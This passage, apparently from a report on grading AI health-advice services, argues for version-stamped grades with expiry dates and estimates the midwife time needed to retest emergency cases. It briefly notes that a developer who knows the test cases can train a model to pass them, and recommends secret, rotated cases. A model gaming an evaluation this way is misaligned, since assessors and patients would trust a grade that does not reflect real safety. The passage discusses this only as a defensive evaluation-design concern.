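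The Committee's five-year cycle is far too slow for services whose models can change within months. A grade should therefore state the model version, the test date and an expiry date. Language and quality need new tests whenever the model changes, but phone ownership may need checking only once a year.

Even a small retest takes hours of skilled work. If an assessor runs 50 emergency cases four times each and two midwives each spend three minutes on every answer, retesting an update takes 20 hours of their combined time. A set that small can miss new faults. A developer who knows the cases can also train a model to pass them, so the assessor has to keep them secret and replace some for each retest.
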